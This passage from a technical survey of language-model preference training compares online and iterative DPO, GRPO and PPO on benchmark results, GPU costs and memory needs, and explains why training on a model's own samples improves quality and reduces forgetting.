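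The ranking of algorithms can also reverse. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues compared online DPO with PPO and RLOO, an online algorithm that, like GRPO, uses the scores of other samples in place of a value network. GPT-4 Turbo judged how often each model beat reference responses:

| | Summaries (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
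| Online DPO | 78.5 | 89.8 | 83.6 |
| RLOO | 80.2 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| PPO | 65.9 | 72.9 | 82.2 |

Online DPO and RLOO are within two points of each other on every task, and PPO does worse than offline DPO on two of the three. The methods learned from different signals, since an AI judge picked the better response for DPO but scored responses numerically for RLOO and PPO. Length could also have helped DPO, whose helpfulness answers averaged 654 characters, compared with 379 for RLOO and 185 for PPO. PPO came first in Xu, Fu and colleagues' experiments and last here, a difference that reflects how hard it is to tune more than its potential.

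### Recent comparisons on reasoning and agent tasks

Newer work on reasoning usually takes GRPO as the standard and doesn't always give DPO fresh data. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trains four sizes of Qwen2.5 on school mathematics. DPO learns from about 1,200 stored preference pairs, while GRPO samples its own solutions to a similar number of problems. The amount of data is roughly equal, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of training on the model's own samples.

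*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) gives the iterative approach a fairer test. It trains Qwen2.5-1.5B with an iterative form of Step-DPO, which applies preference training to individual reasoning steps, and compares this with GRPO on the same prompts under a matched training budget. GRPO was less efficient. The paper describes iterative Step-DPO as easier to implement and control, and more practical for long chains of reasoning, where GRPO's resource demands made it hard to use on larger models. However, Step-DPO is part of the paper's own method, and the model is small. Some of the advantage may also come from the step-level labels, in which case it would be weak evidence about iterative DPO on whole responses.

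*SPOGW* (2025) applies the same alternation between sampling and training to GRPO on agent tasks. It optimises workflows, in which a system carries out a task through a series of connected operations. Generating and evaluating a workflow in the middle of every training step is fragile, so the method collects a batch of results first, updates the policy on them, and repeats the cycle, which the paper calls "iterative offline GRPO". Lanchantin and colleagues had run GRPO only online, but they expected semi-online methods to suit agents because a model can keep learning while slow tasks finish.

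### What developers adopted

Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was the most prominent model family to use repeated rounds of DPO. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a post-training process with millions of examples, rejection sampling (keeping only the best of several responses for further training) and iterative preference optimisation. This process produced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Lanchantin and colleagues used as their starting model. Their experiments therefore measure how much more a model can gain after it has already had this kind of training, and a model with less post-training might respond differently.

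Later pipelines kept DPO but used online reinforcement learning for the last stage. The Allen Institute for AI did this with Tülu 3 in 2024, using rewards that a program could check, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct. It kept the same order for Olmo 3 in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, trained with GRPO on checkable problems at large scale, made the approach famous in early 2025. By that autumn, Bhaskar and colleagues were calling reinforcement learning with checkable rewards the de facto method wherever correct answers are available. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a wider move from preference optimisation to computation at reasoning time, in which models work through a problem at length before they answer.

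This move doesn't show that DPO is the weaker loss, because online DPO did as well as GRPO when Lanchantin and colleagues used the same kind of checkable reward. But a developer that already has a system to generate and score responses throughout training has less to gain from DPO's simplicity, and GRPO can use the scores without first turning them into pairs.

By 2026, GRPO was the baseline for new methods. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces SDPO, which is not a form of DPO despite its name. When Olmo 3 7B was trained on a chemistry task, SDPO took 50 minutes to match the accuracy GRPO reached in five hours. After five hours, SDPO was more than ten percentage points ahead.

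## What the methods cost, and which models and data they depend on

Three rounds of iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model cost roughly $400 to $1,500 in computing at late-2026 rental prices, if nothing goes wrong. The cost is low partly because the method needs only modest hardware, and partly because someone else has already paid for the starting model, the reward model and much of the data.

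### Where the GPU-hours go

These methods use compute to generate responses, score them and train on them, and every failed run adds to the total. Chen and colleagues published timings for SPIN on a 7B model and eight A100 GPUs. Generating 64 responses took 6.69 seconds, and training on 64 pairs took 10 seconds. A round of 50,000 responses therefore needed 1.45 hours of generation. Training took 4.32 hours in the first round and 8.64 hours in each later round, because adding the previous round's pairs doubled the dataset. Three rounds take 26 hours, or 208 GPU-hours, and generation accounts for 17% of that.

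PPO spends more time on generation than on training, the reverse of SPIN. When *NeMo-Aligner* trained a 70B Llama 3 model on 96 H100s, each step took 53.7 seconds, including 35.8 for generation and 8.5 for training. Without a specialised inference engine, a step took 372 seconds. PPO differs from SPIN largely because SPIN generates one response per prompt and trains on it at least twice, while this PPO run used each response for a single update. Iterative DPO typically generates 8 or 16 responses per prompt and trains on two, so generation takes more compute than in SPIN.

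Scoring with a reward model takes little compute because the model processes each response only once. A self-judging model takes more because it has to generate a written evaluation each time it scores a response. Meta-rewarding generates 11 evaluations for each of 35,000 responses, or 385,000 per round, before the meta-judge compares any of them.

Papers rarely report the compute used by failed runs, but *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) shows how much thorough tuning requires. Its DPO experiments on eight models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, used 11,849 H100-hours, not counting jobs that crashed or were cancelled. Evaluation took 29% of the total, and for the smallest model it used more GPU time than training. An ordinary project would try far fewer settings, but iterative methods make each trial longer, because a bad setting may only show up in the second or third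 round. Even a successful run may not improve a model enough to be worth using. In the *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024), DPO improved the larger models so little that their developers kept the SFT versions.

### Which models have to be in memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. With the Adam optimiser and the usual mix of 16- and 32-bit numbers, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and Adam's two running averages. A frozen model needs only two bytes per parameter. At 8 billion parameters, that is 128 GB for a trained model and 16 GB for a frozen one. If every model has 8 billion parameters, the methods compare as follows:

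| Method | Models in training | Frozen models in memory at the same time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| Iterative DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward model, generating copy | 176 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference, reward model, generating copy | 304 GB |

Iterative DPO also needs a generator and a reward model, but it can load them before training starts and then remove them. GRPO needs no reward model when a program can check the answers.

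These totals leave out working memory, which is often larger. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) reports a peak of 77 GB on each of eight H100s, or 616 GB in total, for training an 8B model with DPO. SimPO, which has no reference model, peaked at 69 GB per GPU. Meng and colleagues found it also ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation.

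*Tulu 3* (2024) saved memory by computing and storing the reference model's log-probabilities before training, as Lambert suggests, and by processing winning and losing responses separately instead of in one large batch. These changes barely changed the training loss. Iterative DPO can store the log-probabilities after each round of generation, but fully online DPO can't do this for the whole dataset in advance because the responses don't exist yet.

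Low-rank adapters (LoRA) save more memory by freezing the original weights and training small matrices that modify them, so only those matrices need gradients and optimiser averages. Switching the adapter off also recovers the reference model, which is why the Hermes 3 developers used one for DPO. In *NeMo-Aligner*, LoRA cut the minimum number of 80 GB GPUs for a 70B model from 32 to 8 and barely changed the model's MT-Bench score, though the test used SteerLM, a supervised method.

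PPO can also be made more efficient. *NeMo-Aligner* keeps the reference model's weights in CPU memory and swaps them in when needed, and does the same for the reward model. It can also put the policy and value network on separate clusters, but these must be sized so that neither sits idle, which is the kind of engineering small groups were trying to avoid.

### Separating generation from training

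Iterative DPO generates all of a round's responses before training begins. A group with eight GPUs can therefore use all eight to generate, then to score, then to train. It can also use different hardware for each stage. An 8B generator takes 16 GB of memory plus working space, so it fits on a 24 GB gaming card. Each prompt is independent, so ten such cards in different places can share the work without communicating. If a provider reclaims a cheap interruptible GPU, the group loses only the responses in progress on it. The training GPUs need fast connections because they exchange gradients at every update, but the generators need new weights only once per round.

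In fully online training ($s = 1$), the generator needs the weights from the latest update and the trainer needs responses from those weights, so GPUs reserved for one job sit idle during the other. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that a larger $s$ lets the generator answer all the prompts between two refreshes of its weights in parallel while training continues. The time saved depends on the software. They also note that training on one pair of responses per prompt takes less memory than training on GRPO's whole group.

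### A worked estimate

The *RLHF Workflow* recipe with 8 responses per prompt has three rounds, each with 20,000 new prompts and two passes over all pairs collected so far. Dong and colleagues don't report the type of GPU or the running time, though their batch settings imply eight GPUs. We can estimate the running time from SPIN's timings for a 7B model if we assume that responses are about as long in both methods and, pessimistically, that an H100 is no faster than an A100.

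The estimate of scoring speed assumes that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. For each response in a pair, DPO then needs one forward pass through the reference model and the equivalent of three through the policy, or eight for the pair. Scoring a response with a reward model of similar size takes one forward pass, so scoring 64 responses takes 1.25 seconds, an eighth of the 10 seconds DPO takes to train on 64 pairs.

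The H100 price comes from *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for the GPU marketplace Akash. Most on-demand H100 rentals cost between $2 and $7 an hour, with a median near $3.39 according to one price aggregator.

| Stage | Amount of work | Time per 64, on eight GPUs | GPU-hours | Cost at $3.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 3 × 20,000 × 8 = 480,000 responses | 6.69 s | 112 | $378 |
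| Scoring | 480,000 responses | 1.25 s | 21 | $71 |
| Training | 2 × (20,000 + 40,000 + 60,000) = 240,000 pairs | 10 s | 83 | $282 |
| Total | | | 216 | $731 |

The run costs $431 at $2 an hour and $1,509 at $7. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists prepaid blocks on Amazon's cloud at $5.97, so the run would cost $1,287 there. Sampling 16 responses instead of 8 raises the median-price estimate to $1,180. Longer responses would also cost more, while a faster inference engine would reduce the largest expense. SPIN's three rounds would cost about $704.

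The estimate excludes SFT, reward-model training and evaluation. If four full runs fail for every one that works, the cost rises to about $3,700, which is still small next to the $100,000 to $1 million that Lambert gives for preference-data budgets. Most of the saving over conventional RLHF therefore comes from not buying human labels, and PPO could also use the same existing reward model.

### What a cheap run takes from others

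In their chat experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues used an existing starting model, reward model and judges, and took their prompts from people's conversations with ChatGPT. SPIN and self-rewarding training also relied on other companies' models.

*RLHF Workflow* did its own SFT to avoid Meta's undisclosed training, but still depended on that training in part because its reward model started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the only suitable version available when the project began. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 labelled 68% of the about 849,000 comparisons in the ten preference datasets used to train the reward model. The SFT data also included conversations with ChatGPT and answers written by GPT-4.

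If GPT-4 labels the data that trains the reward model and then judges the finished policy, some of the measured improvement may be a better fit to GPT-4's preferences. The low price applies mainly to English chat, mathematics and code, where good public models and datasets exist. A hospital training on confidential notes, or a team working in a language with few speakers, might have to pay for much of what the estimate treats as free.

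Two of the central studies were expensive. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model had 70 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, training it takes 1,120 GB, which would fill fourteen 80 GB GPUs, not counting the reference model or working memory. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200s for training and 8 for generation, or 16 for generation when they combined chat with mathematics. One day on 40 GPUs is 960 GPU-hours, which costs about $3,250 even at the median price of the older H100. That is more than four times the cost of the worked example. Much of the evidence that small groups rely on therefore came from a company with far more hardware than they have.

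### Debate training at a university

The low cost let academics test debate, a proposed safety method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a model defend different answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Testing this had required reinforcement learning at an AI company. Anthropic had trained a Claude model to debate that way, but this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. At New York University, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained an 8B model to debate for their paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

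The questions were about short stories that only the debaters could read. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both opening speeches. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human judgements, read the speeches, including any quotations, and gave its confidence in each side.

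Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on debates by people and by GPT-4, then ran two rounds of DPO with low-rank adapters. To make preference pairs, they had one debater write two alternative speeches at each turn. This split the debate into two versions after the first turn and four after the second, giving three pairs of speeches. Each speech's reward was the judge's final confidence in that debater's side, averaged over the versions containing the speech. Each round added 7,512 pairs.

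Ordinary DPO would keep only the order of the two rewards. Their loss turns the difference into a target probability $P$ that the first speech, $y_0$, is better than the second, $y_1$:

$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma(C_0 - C_1)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -P\log\sigma(m) - (1-P)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Here $m = h_\theta(y_0) - h_\theta(y_1)$ is the usual DPO margin, and $\gamma$ was 7 for debate. If the judge's confidence is 0.80 after one speech and 0.60 after the other, the target is 80%. If the values are 0.61 and 0.60, the target is 52%, and the loss barely separates the speeches. This loss resembles CREAM's but weights each pair separately. The full loss also has a small likelihood term for the better speech. In a one-round test, two variants that used the logarithm or log-odds of the judge's confidence beat ordinary DPO in 67% and 71% of debates, and both narrowly lost to the version above.

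The final debater won 82.5% of debates against its SFT version. On 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the final debater argued than when two copies of the SFT version did, a statistically significant gain. The preference training rewarded debaters for winning on either side, so it used no information about which answer was correct. For comparison, "consultants" were trained to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. They became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. Debaters learned to quote the story more, while consultants quoted it less and repeated themselves.

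Judges were right 77% of the time with debates, a modest gain over the 75% they scored when they read consultants' arguments for both answers side by side. Rebuttal doesn't seem to explain the gain, since one-turn debates, which allow no rebuttal, worked as well as two-turn ones. Hiding a story from the judge is also a rough stand-in for a real gap in ability. Still, the team obtained a positive result with an 8B model, university computing and donated API credits. They chose DPO over PPO because it was easier to implement and tune. However, they relied heavily on a commercial model as the judge, which had to make about 10,000 judgements per round.

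### The price advantage in 2026

GRPO doesn't need the value network that made PPO so demanding, and free software now makes it much easier to run, but offline DPO is still clearly cheaper. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which used LoRA throughout, three passes through the data took about 33 hours on one H100 with DPO and 80 hours on two to four H100s with GRPO. That is 33 GPU-hours against 160 to 320, or about $110 against $540 to $1,085 at the median price. However, the GRPO time includes generating responses, which iterative DPO also has to do, while the DPO time covers training on existing pairs.

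For a fairer comparison, suppose GRPO used the same 60,000 prompts as the worked example, with 8 responses each, and trained once on every response. Generation and scoring would take the same compute. GRPO would train on all eight responses instead of two, but iterative DPO trains on its pairs repeatedly, so both methods process 480,000 responses in training and total 216 GPU-hours. Training only once on each round's new pairs would lower the DPO total to 153. Iterative DPO's advantage over GRPO therefore lies less in total computation than in lower memory use, simpler software and the ability to use scattered GPUs.

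GRPO also fits on modest hardware if the model is small. *DART-ES* (2026) ran it on models of 0.5B to 3B parameters with four 32 GB GPUs. The paper's own method uses evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the reward, so it needs no backward pass. This method took 15% to 50% less time per step than GRPO, and 42% to 74% less than GRPO with LoRA, so LoRA apparently made GRPO slower even though it saved memory. LoRA's effect on speed depends on the setup, since it made training five times faster per GPU for the 70B model in *NeMo-Aligner*. The *DART-ES* comparison also covers only time per step, and a method with faster steps may need more of them to reach a given score.

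Asynchronous training reduces idle time in online methods by generating new responses while the model trains on slightly older ones. This narrows the efficiency gap between online methods and their substitutes. The approach resembles semi-online DPO, but GRPO is more sensitive than DPO to old responses, and the software has to run generation and training at the same time.

On-policy distillation could take less compute than either. The model generates a response, a stronger teacher model assigns probabilities to every token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. This provides feedback on each token instead of one preference per pair, so one response per prompt is enough. Under the assumptions above, one pass over 60,000 prompts with a 70B teacher would take about 45 GPU-hours, though the model might need more prompts to reach the same quality. In SDPO, which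 learned a chemistry task much faster than GRPO, the model acts as its own teacher. Ordinary distillation, however, requires access to a good teacher's token probabilities, and the teacher's abilities can limit the student, much as the dataset does in SPIN.

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out. When GPUs are this scarce and expensive, a group that can generate responses on whatever GPUs it finds, and needs eight connected GPUs only for training, has an advantage even if it doesn't use fewer GPU-hours in total.

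## Why training on the model's own samples helps

Online RLHF usually beats offline DPO, even though its reward model learns from the same human comparisons that DPO trains on directly. Sampling new responses from the model adds no information about what people want, but doing so even periodically recovers most of online RLHF's advantage.

In most other uses of reinforcement learning this would be no puzzle. A program learning to play a game finds out what really happens when it tries a new move. A language model that tries a new response only gets an estimate from the reward model, and that estimate rests on the old comparisons. What sampling does provide is information about the policy, namely which responses it currently tends to give. (A reward model may also learn more than a policy does from the same comparisons, but sampling could help even if both learned equally well.)

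### A perfect loss and a bad policy

The DPO loss includes only responses in the dataset, as the earlier example with responses A, B and C showed. Xu, Fu and colleagues give a more extreme case with three possible responses and a dataset containing a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with zero DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
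| The policy PPO would find | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$. A policy that nearly always gives the unseen $y_3$, and otherwise gives $y_1$, therefore has the same loss as one that always gives $y_1$.

Sampling from this policy would reveal the problem, because about nine out of ten responses would be $y_3$. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own samples, and here it is infinite because the reference model assigns $y_3$ zero probability. In online RL, the penalty would rule out this policy even if the reward model scored $y_3$ at random.

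Real language models give every response some probability, so the protection is weaker. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ 1% and splits the rest equally between the other two. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.39 for the bad policy and 0.07 for one that always gives $y_1$. If the reward model scores $y_3$ more than about 0.35 above $y_1$, the bad policy has the higher reward after the penalty, and the safety of online training then depends on the reward model's accuracy.

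Xu, Fu and colleagues prove that the policies minimising the DPO loss include every policy PPO could find, even those that exploit errors in the reward model, as well as some that PPO would never find. They then trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some unseen responses too high a reward, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

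### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this example into a general result about coverage. They assume that the responses in the dataset come from the reference model. Coverage is then the largest factor by which a policy can make any response more likely than the reference model does:

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \;\le\; C$$

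*Global* coverage requires this bound to hold for every policy, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. *Local* coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the optimal policy by at most order $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and online RLHF by at most order $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller. DPO has no guarantee without global coverage.

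Local coverage is enough for online RLHF because the KL penalty limits how far its policy can move from the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the reference model achieves an objective of at least $-R$, since it incurs no KL penalty. A policy at KL divergence $D$ from the reference model achieves at most $R - \beta D$. The best policy must do at least as well as the reference model, so its $D$ can't exceed $2R/\beta$. DPO enforces its penalty only on the responses in the dataset, so its policy has no comparable limit on other responses.

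The theorem is more informative about the direction of the difference than about its size. With scores between −5 and 5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence is limited to 100, which still allows a policy to make some responses enormously more likely. Also, DPO fails on the penalised objective, which goes to minus infinity because of its KL term, so people would not necessarily dislike the responses.

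The analysis led to a useful experiment with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the old preference pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no labels or scores.

| Test | Before training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4B model: win rate (%) | | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| Summaries, 1.4B model: KL from reference | | 44.9 | 27.1 |
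| Summaries, 2.8B model: win rate (%) | | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| Summaries, 2.8B model: KL from reference | | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 26.0 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct: MT-Bench | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

Unscored samples can only help by showing what the policy now generates, so some of the benefit of sampling doesn't depend on a reward model. Averaged over three runs, the gain on summarisation is clear for the larger model, but for the smaller one it is less than twice the variation between runs. HyPO still scores below published PPO results on the same task, so other factors may also contribute to PPO's advantage. HyPO also has to generate text throughout training, which loses part of DPO's compute savings.

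DPO can improve a model by moving probability towards unseen responses, even when the winners it trains on become less likely. Song, Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with responses that share features. Suppose three responses have features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a policy initially gives each a third of the probability. The dataset compares only the last two, and the middle one wins. DPO can separate this pair by raising the weight on the first feature by 2 and lowering the weight on the second by 2, which changes the probabilities to 87%, 12% and 2%. Both responses in the dataset are now less likely, and the unseen first response has gained. This improves the model if people like the first feature, but the same mechanism will favour a bad response if it happens to share the winner's features.

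### The same responses in a different order

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind found that adding the missing responses to the dataset, a simple remedy for poor coverage, mostly doesn't work.

In the experiment, an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, trained on human comparisons, replaced human judges and relabelled every pair in the dataset, so the correct preferences were known. Offline training used these pairs directly. For online training, a 770-million-parameter preference model was trained on the same pairs and then judged new samples from the policy. The policies also had 770 million parameters. Both kinds of training used IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls the gap between winner and loser towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. The golden model judged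 the finished policies against a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

The four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and user votes from Chatbot Arena. Tang, Guo and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, since a method might otherwise look better only because it had moved further. On every dataset, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. Online training generally did better at the same distance and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness. The team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning doesn't explain the difference.

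Next they saved every labelled pair from an online run. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because each update uses the same data. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again. The shuffled dataset contains the same prompts, responses and labels, so it has the same coverage, but performance was hardly better than with the original offline data. Mild shuffling did no harm, and results got worse only as the order became more random. This fits the evidence that a generator can lag some way behind the policy.

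It matters when the policy trains on a response, as well as whether the data includes it. A pair from late in the online run compares two responses that the final policy might give. At the start of training, the policy would write neither, so learning which is better does little to correct its current mistakes.

The order of the data mattered less in some settings. On the Chatbot Arena data, shuffled training came much closer to online training. When Tang, Guo and colleagues replaced IPO with plain SFT on the winner of each pair, shuffled data did about as well as online data. As they enlarged the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank considerably on two of three tasks. The gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of online training's advantage in today's larger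 models than it did in the main experiment.

### Pairs from a better policy

Tang, Guo and colleagues tested whether offline training falls short simply because its responses are too poor. They sampled both responses in every pair from the final policy of online training and had the golden model label them. A fresh policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model, although both responses in each pair were far better than the SFT model's usual output.

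This conflicts with the theory of IPO, which predicts that training will produce a policy at least somewhat better than the one that generated the data. The prediction assumes that the data include every possible response. But a strong policy generates a narrow range of good responses, so its pairs contain few of the mistakes the SFT model makes.

Two further datasets help separate closeness to the starting model from the contrast between winner and loser:

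| Source of the two responses | Close to the SFT model? | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Yes | Good |
| SFT model and an early online policy | One side | Good |
| Early and final online policies | No | Poor |
| Final online policy, both sides | No | Poor |

The original responses count as close to the SFT model because Tang, Guo and colleagues had trained it on both the winners and the losers. The better results came from including at least one response close to the SFT model, not from a larger contrast between the two responses. Which of the two good datasets did better depended on the task. Training the SFT model on both winners and losers also gave the study's offline baseline favourable data, since a public dataset written by unrelated models would usually be further from the starting policy.

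### Better at judging, worse at writing

An offline policy can learn to pick the preferred response in a pair, which is what DPO trains it to do, without learning to write good responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues used each policy's implicit reward to predict which response was preferred in pairs from the dataset. Offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time. Online policies did no better than chance, yet they wrote better responses. Accuracy also had almost no relation to response quality among the offline policies.

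The DPO loss depends on probability ratios, which helps explain how a policy can reduce its loss on a fixed dataset while its usual answers stay the same. Lowering a response's probability from one in a billion to one in ten billion changes its implicit reward as much as lowering it from one in two to one in twenty, but only the second change noticeably affects what users see. A fixed dataset can contain many responses that the policy almost never gives, and the policy can reduce its loss by changing the probabilities of those. When the policy supplies the samples, responses appear in proportion to how often it gives them, so training concentrates on the responses users are likely to see.

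Policies trained online are poor at classifying which of two responses is better, because their training pairs keep changing. Once a policy has learned to separate one batch of its responses, it starts generating different ones, so it never trains for long on a fixed set of pairs. Tang, Guo and colleagues found that even on their own samples, none of their policies could pick the better response significantly more often than chance. That result may not apply to larger models, since in DICE the implicit reward was useful for judging the policy's own responses.

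### Sampling and the negative gradient

Unlike ordinary SFT, online DPO trains on the policy's own samples and explicitly lowers the probability of the losing responses. Lowering their probability is called the negative gradient, and PPO does the same to responses that score below expectation. Tajwar and colleagues separated the effects of on-policy sampling and the negative gradient in increasingly realistic experiments.

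The simplest problem had a vocabulary of 100 tokens, responses of ten tokens and a known reward. In one version, the reference model rarely produced the best responses. In the other, the best responses were close to those it was already likely to produce. With the total number of samples fixed, drawing smaller batches more often from the latest policy sped up learning in both versions, but by much less in the second.

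They then trained language models to write responses of a particular length, so they could measure success exactly. The reward model still had to learn this goal from preference pairs.

| Goal | Best responses under the reference model | Effect of fresher samples | Effect of a negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | Rare | Clear gain | Clear gain |
| As short as possible, with mostly very short responses in the data | Rare | Larger gain | Clear gain |
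| Close to the average length | Common | Little or none | Little or none |

When the target was close to the average length, offline SFT on the winners did about as well as any other method. A group that only wants to make a model's existing behaviour more consistent may therefore need neither fresh samples nor DPO. In the other two cases, DPO on fresh samples learned faster and ended up better than offline DPO, PPO, or SFT on fresh samples, so fresh sampling and the negative gradient helped more together than either did alone.

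The results carried over to real preference data, though Tajwar and colleagues didn't test them all on the same models. On AlpacaFarm, a 1.4-billion-parameter model earned higher rewards when its updates used fresher samples, with either a reinforcement-learning method or reward-weighted SFT. In offline training, DPO improved the model more than SFT on the winning responses did, on AlpacaFarm and with a 7B Mistral model on UltraFeedback. Taking several updates on the same samples wasn't always harmful. PPO did about as well with eight passes as with one, probably because its clipping rule excludes responses that the policy has moved too far from. SFT on the best samples improved with a second pass but got worse with many more.

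Tajwar and colleagues explain both benefits through the two directions of KL divergence. As Lambert points out, the directions differ in where the samples come from. SFT minimises the forward KL, which averages over the target's responses, and RL minimises the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own. Let $p$ be the current policy and $q$ the target. If every response has its own adjustable score, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of $y$ by the following amounts, apart from a constant:

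$$\text{forward: } \eta\,\big(q(y) - p(y)\big) \qquad\quad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p(y)\Big[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

Suppose the policy gives three responses probabilities of 30%, 5% and 65%, and the target is 45%, 20% and 35%. The first two are both 15 points too low, so a gradient step on the forward KL raises both of their logits by $0.15\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A step on the reverse KL raises the first logit by $0.19\eta$ and the second by only $0.08\eta$. It favors the good response that the policy already gives fairly often. With unlimited training, either objective would reach the target, but real training stops early, and by then the reverse KL may have moved more probability to at least some of the good responses.

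A negative gradient has a similar effect. If the policy stopped giving a response that had a probability of 20%, and the others grew in proportion, a response at 40% would rise to 50%, while one at 4% would rise only to 5%. Most of the freed probability goes to responses the policy already favours. Offline training doesn't check whether those responses are good, but with fresh samples they soon appear in the data and the reward model scores them. This may be why negative gradients and on-policy sampling work well together.

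### Less forgetting

A model that improves at one task can get worse at others. Two groups found in 2025 that training on the model's own samples greatly reduces this forgetting, although they mainly compared RL with SFT instead of testing DPO.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models separately on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic game (Countdown). After each run, they measured the average drop on the other tasks and on extra mathematics and safety tests. SFT used correct responses from a 70B Llama model. REINFORCE is a basic online RL method that here simply makes the policy's correct responses more likely. Each cell shows the gain on the target task, then the drop elsewhere, in percentage points:

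| Model and target | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

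REINFORCE often improved less than SFT on the target task, which alone could explain some of its smaller drops on other tasks. But with Qwen on Countdown, REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and lost nothing on other tasks, while SFT lost 29 points on them. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models on IFEval, so the penalty isn't the main reason for the reduced forgetting either.

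SFT on correct responses from the starting model still caused a lot of forgetting, but generating new responses at the start of each epoch largely fixed this. In tests on two Qwen models, SFT with refreshed responses matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task, with little or no forgetting compared with GRPO. Iterative DPO refreshes its responses on a similar schedule, so it might get the same benefit, but this experiment doesn't show that.

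Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested the roles of sampling and the negative gradient more directly. They trained a 3B Qwen model on science questions with four methods. GRPO uses both fresh samples from the model and a negative gradient, while a version that learns only from correct samples keeps the fresh samples but has no negative gradient. Offline SimPO has a negative gradient but no fresh samples, and SFT has neither. The models trained on fresh samples forgot little, while the one trained with SimPO forgot about as much as the one trained with SFT. The negative gradient can therefore help a model learn a new task, as Tajwar and colleagues found, without protecting what it already knows.

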